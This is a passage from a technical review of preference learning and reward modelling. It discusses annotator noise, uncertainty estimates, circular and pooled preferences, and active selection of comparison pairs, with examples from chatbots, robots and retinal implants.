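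The plateau is weak evidence about how consistent people are. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the unchecked pairs added in the second stage had labels that didn't originally come from people. Checking also relied partly on language models and an earlier reward model. If those models apply the same standards as the benchmarks, checking could raise the scores without bringing the trained model closer to what people in general prefer.

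Smaller experiments in the same work suggest that some human mistakes come from missing information. The starting reward model scored 71.0. When annotators checked pairs by reading only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw a description of the task and what to look for, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and other tools. Before the experiment, the three batches of pairs had produced models within 0.6 points of each other, so differences between the batches can't explain the largest gain. An annotator who doesn't look up a fact may give the same wrong answer every time, which would count as reliable in a test–retest study.

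### Sorting the errors

If a model estimates its own uncertainty, researchers can group the held-out pairs by the predicted utility gap and by how uncertain that gap is, then count the errors in each group. Many errors are normal when the gap is small. If the errors are concentrated among pairs with uncertain gaps, more trials should help.

The most informative pairs are those where the model predicts a large score gap with little uncertainty. At a gap of 3, a Bradley–Terry model should be wrong on about 5 pairs in 100. If it is wrong on 15, the noise it assumes can't explain the excess. People may sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, or the model may have the wrong form. Repeating those 15 comparisons would help tell which.

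This check is only as good as the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* compares four common ways to produce them for reward models:

- training 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model and measuring how much their scores differ
- doing the same with eight lightly modified copies of the whole model
- randomly switching off parts of one model 20 times
- calculating a posterior distribution for the weights of a single linear layer

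A prediction counted as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses didn't overlap. Each method was credited for confident predictions that were right and penalised for those that were wrong. The linear method came first in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, which had already learned from 26 million comparisons. Larger models tended to be overconfident.

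These results measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as separating noise from poor coverage. If two responses score 1.00 and 1.02, each with a margin of 0.05, their ranges overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident. But the model has already estimated both scores precisely, so collecting more data about them would add little. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to look separately at the gap between the scores and the uncertainty in each score.

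The linear method comes closest to measuring coverage alone. If z is the feature list for a response, its uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is a constant that sets the initial uncertainty. Reversing an answer swaps z⁺ and z⁻, which leaves the product unchanged. The uncertainty u therefore depends only on which pairs people compared, not on what they answered, so it can't be used to measure how noisy the answers are. In the chair example, uncertainty about armrest height falls when the training pairs differ in armrest height, whether the sitter answers carefully or at random. The answers don't affect u because the formula leaves out a set of weights that would make the calculation more accurate but slower.

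Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tried to detect both kinds of uncertainty with one measure. Their model gives every response a mean score and a standard deviation. They define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution of scores and those of other responses. When two distributions have the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the overlap is

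e^(−Δ²/(8σ²))

The researchers simulated noise by reversing a growing share of the training answers. The average overlap rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. They simulated poor coverage by testing the model on mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese, all unlike its training data. The overlap was higher there than on ordinary chat. The scores from two other methods, including an ensemble of five reward models, changed much less in both tests.

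Because the overlap rises in both cases, a high value doesn't identify the cause. The formula depends only on the ratio of Δ to σ, so reversing answers could increase the overlap just by pulling the means together, as it would in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the test on unfamiliar data, the researchers measured overlap among responses from the same dataset. Responses that are equally good would have a high overlap even if the model had estimated every score correctly.

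Differences between an ensemble's members are meant to reflect missing information. With enough training data, they shouldn't grow much when the answers become noisier, so a weak response to reversed labels isn't necessarily a fault. Failing to respond to unfamiliar text is more serious, because that is the situation the ensemble is supposed to detect.

### Simulating the experiment

Simulation lets researchers add or remove each source of error separately. They start with several utility functions that fit the real data and treat each one in turn as the truth. They then simulate answers to the same comparisons the person made, refit the model and measure its accuracy on simulated held-out pairs. They should set the noise level so that simulated answers to repeated comparisons agree as often as the person's real answers did.

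Here is an invented example.

| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no noise | 85% |
| Simulated, noise in training answers only | 80% |
| Simulated, noise in training and held-out answers | 73% |
| Real | 65% |

The simulated people in the first row never contradict themselves, so the 15-point loss there comes from limited coverage alone. Noise in the training answers accounts for another 5 points and noise in the held-out answers for another 7. The last 8 points are unexplained. They could come from misspecification, but the real preferences might also be less smooth than the simulated ones, in which case the simulation underestimated the loss from limited coverage. Repeating the simulation with several length scales shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed smoothness.

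An older experiment shows why final accuracy or performance alone can't identify whether noisy answers or too few trials caused the errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. A simulated teacher chose the clip with the higher known reward, but a fixed share of its answers were reversed at random. The table gives the average scores for a walking task. The third column uses the formula above to estimate the equivalent number of error-free answers, multiplying the number of answers by (1 − 2q)².

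| Answers | Error rate | Equivalent error-free answers | Walking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 80 | 493 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 741 |
| 500 | 20% | 180 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 894 |
| 500 | 10% | 320 | 909 |

The scores follow the third column closely. A robot trained on 1,000 answers with a 20% error rate walked about as well as one trained on 500 answers with a 10% error rate. Both scored about 900, so the score alone can't be used to tell which teacher gave the answers. Results were similar for a four-legged robot and for a robot arm that presses a button. The formula is only a rough guide, because each condition had just five runs and RIME also tries to detect and correct reversed answers.

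Unlike this simulated teacher, real people make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where mistakes usually matter less. Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips by giving 100 answers. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function experts had written by hand, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row.

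If 40% of the answers had been reversed at random, each would have carried at most 0.03 bits about the experts' preferences, or about 3 bits for all 100. A robot probably could not have learned to do backflips from 3 bits, even after practising a wide range of movements. More likely, many of the disagreements were about clips that were roughly equally good, or the students had their own consistent idea of a good backflip. The researchers call the 40% an error rate, but they would have needed to repeat some comparisons to find out how much of it was inconsistency.

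### Can software find the wrong answers?

Repeating comparisons takes time and money, so an automatic estimate of the noise would be useful. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab, which looks for mislabelled data, to five public datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences based on Reddit votes, but only 1.4% to 6.1% of each of the other three.

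Cleanlab compares each label with the predictions of a trained model and flags labels that disagree strongly enough. Either the label or the model could be wrong, and the flag doesn't show which.

There is a serious possibility that the model is wrong here, because Pan and colleagues treat preference learning as scoring one response at a time. HH-RLHF contains comparisons, but they list 321,600 samples for it, exactly twice the number of comparisons in its training set. This suggests that they split each pair into a good response and a bad one, even though the losing response may also be good.

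Suppose the two responses in every pair are independent draws from the same range of quality, and people always choose the better one. Both responses are below average in a quarter of the pairs, so a quarter of the winners are below average. Likewise, a quarter of the losers are above average. The best possible model that sees one response at a time would therefore disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. The figure can approach 50% if the two responses in a pair are usually similar in quality, as they may be when they answer the same prompt. Cleanlab doesn't flag every disagreement, so these figures don't predict its results, but they show that high rates are possible without any human mistakes.

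The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. The three datasets with low rates contain ratings of individual responses, such as helpfulness scored from 0 to 4, while the two with high rates consist of comparisons. Individual ratings suit a model that judges one response at a time.

The high estimates also conflict with how well reward models perform. If 39% of the answers in HH-RLHF were random errors, even a perfect model could match only 61% of the held-out answers. For SHP, the limit would be 52%. Reward models considerably exceed both limits. The estimates could be right only if many of the errors followed a pattern that models can learn, rather than being random noise.

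Pan and colleagues use the estimated noise rate to decide how much data to ignore during training. Their method, SelectiveRM, is based on the assumption that similar responses deserve similar scores, and it tends to drop labels that disagree with those of similar responses. With 20% of the labels in the three rating datasets reversed, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. The method helps with errors of this kind, but the test doesn't show what happens when an unusual label is correct. For example, two answers to a programming question may differ by a single character, with only one of them working. A method relying on this assumption could drop a label that correctly distinguishes them.

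Researchers can check such an estimate directly by showing the original annotators a random sample of the flagged comparisons again and counting how often they change their answers.

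## Which errors remain when answers are plentiful?

More answers, or more consistent ones, won't fix a model whose form can't match how people choose. This mismatch can occur when the choices fit no single ranking, when the data mix people with different tastes, or when engineers make wrong assumptions about the person or the device.

### Choices that fit no single ranking

Suppose a person compares three chairs hundreds of times and chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. A model that gives every chair one utility must rank them. If it ranks them A, B, C, it predicts the more likely answer for two of the pairs and the less likely answer for the third. With equal numbers of each pair, its accuracy is (60 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 53.3%, and no other ranking does better. A model that predicts each pair separately reaches 60%.

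*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a simple check for this problem. In a Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the difference in their utilities, f(A) − f(B). These differences cancel around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, so the log-odds must add up to zero. For this sitter, each is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and the total is 1.22, so no set of utilities can reproduce all three probabilities.

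Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then approaches the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. This divergence is the extra loss from predicting the model's probability instead of the true one. If every pair appears equally often, the closest fit gives all three chairs the same utility. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.673 for the true probabilities, so the misfit is easy to overlook.

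The compromise can be worse when some pairs appear more often than others. Suppose the A–B and B–C pairs each appear ten times as often as the C–A pair. The fitted model gives A a 57.5% chance against B, B a 57.5% chance against C, and A a 65% chance against C. The sitter chooses C over A 60% of the time, so the model's strongest prediction is for the one pair it gets wrong. Its accuracy on held-out answers with the same mix of pairs is still 59%, almost the maximum. If the A–B pair were the rare one instead, the model would rank the chairs B, C, A, moving A from first place to last even though the sitter's taste had not changed.

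Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry form is exactly right if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent. A response's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share among the winners to its share among the losers. If a response makes up 2% of winners and 1% of losers, its utility is ln 2, or about 0.69.

If developers take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, the Bradley–Terry form will fit perfectly, but the utilities will only measure how much more typical each response is of the strong model than of the weak one. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a reward model has learned what people like.

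### Are people's preferences really circular?

People can make circular choices without having circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an adviser who picks a meeting place from two options at a time. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday and always picks the nearer place, so the adviser's preferences on any one day form an ordinary ranking.

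A single ranking predicts at most 56% of the adviser's choices, and a model that treats each pair separately predicts 67%. A model that also takes the day as an input predicts all of them. In this case, the errors come from missing context.

Regenwetter and colleagues use an inequality to test whether a person's choices could come from a changing mixture of ordinary rankings. If so, then for any three options

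P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The sitter passes, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would fail, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. The researchers reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of supposedly circular preferences in people and animals. In the datasets they tested, violations of the inequality were no more common than chance would produce.

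This doesn't rule out circular preferences. A person with a truly circular preference who made a mistake 40% of the time would also produce the 60% pattern and pass the test. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to separate the two explanations using response times, since people tend to answer faster when a choice is easy. They reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries, and looked for preferences they could establish from the choices and response times regardless of the form of the noise. Where they could establish preferences over a cycle of lotteries, those preferences were truly circular in 19% of cycles in one experiment and 14% in the other.

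The most common circular preferences involved a series of small trade-offs. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to the lottery they started with. Similar chains might occur when someone adjusts a chair or an exoskeleton in small steps, but the percentages for lotteries don't carry over to other choices.

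There is little direct evidence about circular preferences for chatbot replies. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* both test models that can represent circular preferences, but on preferences that researchers constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses replies rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and decides different pairs by different qualities. One reply might beat another on honesty, then lose to a third on helpfulness.

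*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) added a fourth reply that beat the three in the circle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned which reply was best, then to 100% as they learned the circle. Knowing the best reply and guessing on the other three pairs would give 75%. Models that combined a ranking with a circular part learned faster than a purely pairwise model, and a pairwise model with too few dimensions never learned the circle. Flexible models can therefore learn circles, but it is still an open question how many human answers contain them.

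Ordinary preference data can't show whether preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because detecting a circle requires comparing at least three options with one another. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) fit the best single set of scores, then add up the squared gaps between each pair's average result and the fitted difference. A total too large to be explained by noise indicates circles. They found lasting circles in the results of professional basketball teams, but they prove that the test has no power when the compared pairs form no closed loops.

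Detecting circular preferences directly requires comparisons that form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. LineCoSpar's comparisons of successive gaits form no loops unless a gait comes up again, and most responses in reward modelling appear in only one comparison. Even with the right pairs, roughly 200 answers, or about 65 per pair, are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a circle in which each of three options is preferred to the next 60% of the time, at the 5% significance level.

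### Pooling people who differ

The adviser example also works with three people instead of three days. Suppose a third of sitters rank the chairs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each sitter is consistent, but the pooled answers form a cycle in which two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

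Dong and colleagues show that such cycles become more visible as a reward model's features improve. A model whose features can't distinguish chair A from chair C has to give both the same utility, so it misses a real difference. Once the features can distinguish them, the model has to fit the whole cycle, which no utilities can do. The researchers divide the avoidable loss into loss from features that merge different responses and loss from inconsistent pooled preferences. On jokes, types of sushi and synthetic data, adding features reduced the loss from merging but increased the loss from inconsistency. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

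However, a rise in the total would more likely come from limited data or imperfect fitting, because cycles alone can't explain it. If the extra features only add distinctions, a model can ignore them and do as well as before. In the three-chair example, the lowest possible loss is the same with either set of features.

Pooling also distorts choices between just two options. Suppose 60% of people favour chair A by 0.5 and 40% favour chair B by 3. People who favour A choose it 62% of the time, while people who favour B choose A 5% of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 39% of the pooled comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers puts B ahead by 0.44. This matches neither the head count, where A leads by 60 to 40, nor the average utility, where B leads by 0.9.

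Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the distortion, because the held-out answers come from the same mixture of people. The model predicts B and is right 61% of the time, the best possible score without information about who is answering. Its probabilities are also perfectly calibrated. A model that predicted the chair most people prefer would score 39%, and one given each person's group would score 75%.

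A stronger preference affects the pooled result only by making a person's answers more consistent, and this effect soon levels off. If the 40% favoured B by 30 instead of 3, the share of answers choosing A would drop only from 39% to 37%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes cases where this limit puts the wrong option ahead. For example, if 70% of people favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 10, the pooled answers choose A 51% of the time, although the average utility favours B by 2.3.

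Aouad and colleagues prove a more general version for utilities that are weighted sums of features. If the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, up to a common scale. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, p(1 − p), so people with the clearest preferences get the least weight. Someone whose answers typically split 62 to 38 gets a weight of 0.24, while a typical split of 95 to 5 gives 0.05.

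### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different training loss to correct this. The loss in their sign estimator depends only on whether the model ranked the chosen option higher, not on the probability it gave each answer. They prove that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this method recovers the order of the average utilities.

To test it, they simulated 200 real people by prompting GPT-4o-mini with summaries of those people's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. They recorded each simulated person's probability of preferring one chatbot reply to another across 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a utility function with 2,880 features to each simulated person, generated training answers from these functions and treated the functions' average as the truth.

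Standard training produced weights at an angle of 63° to the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means unrelated. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°, and the share of pairs that the model ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. Predictions improved less than the angles might suggest. If feature differences were spread equally in all directions, an angle of 63° would mean different rankings on 35% of pairs (63/180), rather than 12%. Much of the angular error is probably in combinations of features that rarely differ between replies.

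The simulated people's utilities weren't symmetric, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the assumption of symmetry. It also beat a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a model to each. But the simulated people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which real people may not follow.

The sign estimator can't correct every case. In the 70–30 example, it also chooses A, because A wins most of the pooled answers. Its proof doesn't apply there because the utilities aren't symmetric. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that no method can recover average utility in general. The guaranteed error also falls only with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as many answers, compared with four times for standard training when the model has the right form.

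### Disagreements about taste

How much annotators differ depends on the dataset. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

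| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The AI's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
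| Errors | Mistakes or made-up facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotation errors. Their categories support this only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. The researchers also agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two annotators could also disagree about replies of different lengths because one of them doesn't care about length and answers at random. Indifference is a less likely explanation when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, as they did for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

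The same work provides direct evidence that a model's accuracy may not reflect how it handles disagreement. The researchers compared ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models with models that predict both a mean and a variance for each reply's score. The second kind learned from the full range of annotators' answers, including ties and the strength of each preference. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also measured how well it distinguished pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they largely agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

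| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority answers | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all answers | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The models are almost equally accurate, but only the one with variances detects disagreement better than chance, and not very well. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a model to show disagreement by giving two divisive replies nearly equal scores, but training on every annotator's answer didn't produce that result.

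### What pairwise answers can't show

Pairwise data also don't show which preferences go together. For example, if people compare two mesh chairs and a leather one, and every pair splits them 50–50, their overall favourites could still be divided in different ways. If people's liking for each chair is unrelated to their liking for the others, each chair is the favourite of a third of people. But if the mesh chairs are nearly identical, so that anyone who likes one will like the other, the leather chair is the favourite of half the people and each mesh chair of a quarter.

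Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that this problem is general. They study the correlated probit model, in which the options' utilities are normally distributed across people and can be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities, so even unlimited pairwise answers can't identify the right combination.

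With three options, pairwise comparisons can't determine the model because they give only three probabilities, while the model has four unknown numbers even after researchers fix the zero point and scale. Asking people to pick the best of all three options adds two more independent probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these are enough to determine the averages and correlations, and that the same approach works for any larger number of options.

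They also give a method whose required number of answers grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and show that no method can do much better. The guarantee isn't a practical guide to sample size because it includes a factor of 1/γ^24, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every ordering of three options. Three options have six orderings, so γ can't exceed 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18.

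Because the competing models make identical pairwise predictions, no held-out pair can show which one is right. The difference between them matters when people choose from a longer menu, or when a developer wants to use someone's earlier choices to predict later ones. If people's tastes are stable, developers can recover the missing information by recording who gave each answer. A person who compares A with B, B with C and A with C reveals the same ranking as someone who orders all three at once.

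### When a pooled model is enough

A pooled model may be good enough when a developer has to give everyone the same reply, since no single reply can satisfy people who want opposite things. To choose the reply that a randomly chosen user is most likely to pick over the alternative, the developer needs only the pooled probability. Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an established voting rule.

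Average utility isn't obviously a better target. A strong preference and a consistently reported one can produce the same pairwise answers, so Aouad and colleagues have to assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. In the 60–40 example, the two groups might care equally, but the people who favour B might answer more carefully. The average utility would then give them too much weight.

The argument for pooling different people's answers is weaker when one option is much worse for a minority. A chair that 70% of people slightly prefer and 30% find painful is a poor choice for a waiting room, even if it wins 51% of comparisons. Pooling is also hard to justify for an exoskeleton that engineers can tune to each wearer.

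### Wrong assumptions about the person or device

Engineers often combine a preference model with a model of the device or its user, and either model can be wrong. A retinal implant, for example, stimulates cells in the eye so that a blind person sees spots of light. The size, shape and brightness of the spots vary between people, so the same stimulation can produce a recognisable digit for one person and a smear for another.

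Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, tested whether preferences could correct for such differences. Seventeen sighted students looked at simulations of what an implant user would see. A neural network, the encoder, chose the stimulation for each target image based on 13 numbers describing the user's vision. The researchers gave each participant a random set of these numbers, which the search could not access.

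In each of 60 comparisons, the participant picked which of two simulated images looked more like a digit described in words. A Gaussian-process model used the answers to estimate the 13 numbers and choose the next pair. The participant then made 39 more comparisons to evaluate the optimized encoder against simpler ones. The standard method in current implants scales the stimulation at each electrode to the brightness of the matching part of the image.

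The researchers ran the experiment under three conditions. The table shows how many participants preferred the optimized encoder, the average log-odds of choosing it over the standard method, and the probability those log-odds imply.

| Condition | Participants preferring the optimized encoder | Log-odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assumptions | 16 of 17 | 6.70 | 99.9% |
| Stimulation thresholds wrong by up to 300% | 17 of 17 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
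| User's vision outside the encoder's training range | 14 of 17 | 1.95 | 88% |

The search worked well even with wrong thresholds, perhaps because it didn't need to find the true 13 numbers. Any values that produced a clear image were good enough, so an error in one assumption could cancel out an error in another. The search worked less well when the user's vision was unlike anything in the encoder's training data, and all the methods produced distorted images in that case. If the encoder can't produce a clear image for someone, further comparisons can only help find the least bad one.

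Like the LineCoSpar validation, this study tests whether optimization succeeds, not whether the model predicts people's choices. Its evaluation compared finished encoders, and the standard encoder often produced unrecognisable shapes.

Simulated users in earlier work tended to choose the image with the smaller pixel-by-pixel error. The participants agreed with a simulated user in only about 50% of trials, the rate expected from guessing. After optimization, the error was 0.27 with real participants and 0.07 with simulated ones. Schoinas and colleagues conclude that people weren't judging pixel accuracy alone.

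The 50% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the search selected comparisons for being hard to predict and the simulated users also made some random choices. But if people care about whether a digit is recognisable, a model of preferences over pixels will keep making the same mistakes however many answers it is trained on.

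## Which comparisons should a limited number of trials be spent on?

The best comparisons depend on what the model is for. Suppose the office-chair sitter likes settings A and B and dislikes C and D, but the model can't yet predict which setting the sitter prefers within either pair. If the goal is to find a good setting, the next trial should compare A with B. If the goal is to predict the sitter's choices across the whole space, comparing C with D may be more useful, especially if the model has little data on uncomfortable settings.

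LineCoSpar searched for one good gait, while ROIAL mapped a whole region of gaits. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between finding better options to recommend and learning a person's utility function. Most of what follows is about learning the utility function, because that is mainly what held-out accuracy measures.

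### Three ways to choose a pair

Random selection ignores earlier answers, so it needs no model, and a mistaken early answer can't lead to a poor choice of later pairs. But it uses many trials on pairs whose answers are easy to predict.

A second approach is to ask about the pairs for which the model's predicted probability of either item being preferred is nearest 50%. These answers are the hardest to predict, but the rule doesn't separate pairs with too little data for a reliable prediction from pairs that the data already show to be tied.

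Selection by information gain avoids this problem. It picks the pair with the highest mutual information between the answer and the utilities, the measure of epistemic uncertainty described earlier. Researchers estimate mutual information by drawing many plausible utility functions from the model and comparing their choice probabilities for each candidate pair. It is highest when the functions make confident but conflicting predictions. The method works only if the model represents its uncertainty reasonably well.

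Both close-pair selection and information gain are forms of active selection, because the next comparison depends on what the model has learned so far.

### The information in one answer

If utility is a weighted sum of features and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, there is a simple formula for how much an answer says about the weights. Let x be the list of feature differences between the two options, and p the probability of choosing the first. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain, the answer contributes

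p(1 − p)xxᵀ

to a matrix called the Fisher information. With many answers, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

With one feature, the contribution is just p(1 − p)x². Suppose only seat height matters, in units that give it a weight of 1.

| Height difference x | Chance of choosing the higher seat | p(1 − p) | Information |
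|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The closest pair has the largest p(1 − p) but gives the least information, because the sitter's answer would be nearly a coin flip whatever the weight was. If the true weight were 2 instead of 1, the chance of choosing the higher seat in that pair would rise only from 52.5% to 55%. At a difference of 2.4, where the information is greatest, the chance would rise from 92% to 99%. At a difference of 10, the sitter would almost always choose the higher seat with either weight.

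With several features, two options can differ a lot and still be close in utility. Suppose seat height has a weight of 1 and backrest recline a weight of −1. A chair that is two units higher than another and reclines two units further has the same utility, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25 and x is large too. The answers help show whether height matters more than recline, but not how strongly the sitter feels about both, since doubling both weights would leave the chairs tied.

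The order of the options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so ties between very different options are excellent for learning a ranking. A model that must also give accurate probabilities needs some pairs in which one option is strongly preferred.

Each answer gives information about only one combination of weights, so researchers need varied pairs to learn all the weights. A D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. If every pair has the same x and there are two or more weights, the determinant is zero however many answers people give.

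Some designs leave out p(1 − p) and choose pairs with widely spread feature differences. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. They give a contested pair the same priority as an obvious one if the feature differences are the same. Including p(1 − p) is difficult because p depends on the weights that researchers are trying to learn, so they have to use the current model's estimate, which may be poor at the start.

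The choice of annotator matters too. The same work selects annotators and conversations together, an approach that Liu and colleagues discuss in their statistical review of RLHF. If an annotator's consistency β multiplies the utility gap, the information becomes β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. On a tied pair, doubling β quadruples the information. On an obvious pair, a more consistent annotator can give less information. With a utility gap of 3, an annotator with β = 1 gives over four times as much information as one with β = 2, whose answer is almost certain in advance. Choosing annotators this way requires knowing each one's β, which researchers would have to estimate from repeated answers or from agreement with others.

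### Testing the rules on reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, chose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs, labeled them and retrained the reward model. The labels came from an existing reward model instead of people. The features came from the last layer of the network being trained, so the linear formula was only an approximation.

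The two D-optimal methods ranked responses to new prompts better than the other methods and gave steadier results from run to run. They also did better with small batches, probably because frequent retraining kept their estimates of p up to date. Frequent retraining is practical when it takes a few minutes and collecting human answers takes much longer.

Comparing responses with similar predicted scores worked well in an earlier experiment. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used its probabilities to predict the score gap between responses. They generated eight responses to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and used a reward model to judge only one pair per prompt. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted gap led to better results than choosing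 at random, while choosing the largest gap led to worse ones. When they instead selected pairs from across the whole dataset, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 made the final model worse.

A simulated judge probably makes close pairs look more useful than they would be with people. A fixed reward model always picks the same response from a pair, even when the two score almost the same, whereas a person might choose nearly at random.

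### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers normally ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require this, and Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can be more informative. Responses from one language model to one prompt are often about equally good. The average utility gap is larger between responses to different prompts because the model also handles some prompts better than others.

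Suppose the utilities of responses to any one prompt have a variance of 1, and the average utility also varies between prompts with a variance of 1. A Bradley–Terry judge with c = 1 then picks the better response in about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs. More correct answers don't always mean more information (see the seat-height table). But same-prompt pairs often have small utility gaps and similar features, so widening the differences tends to help.

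Sun and colleagues tested same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons, varying how much the same-prompt responses differed in score. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Two randomly chosen responses had an average score gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets contain many uninformative comparisons.

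Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt pairs improved every selection method, especially close-pair selection. Based on the formula, this may be because two responses to the same prompt that are close in utility can also have similar features, while responses to different prompts can be equally good and have very different features.

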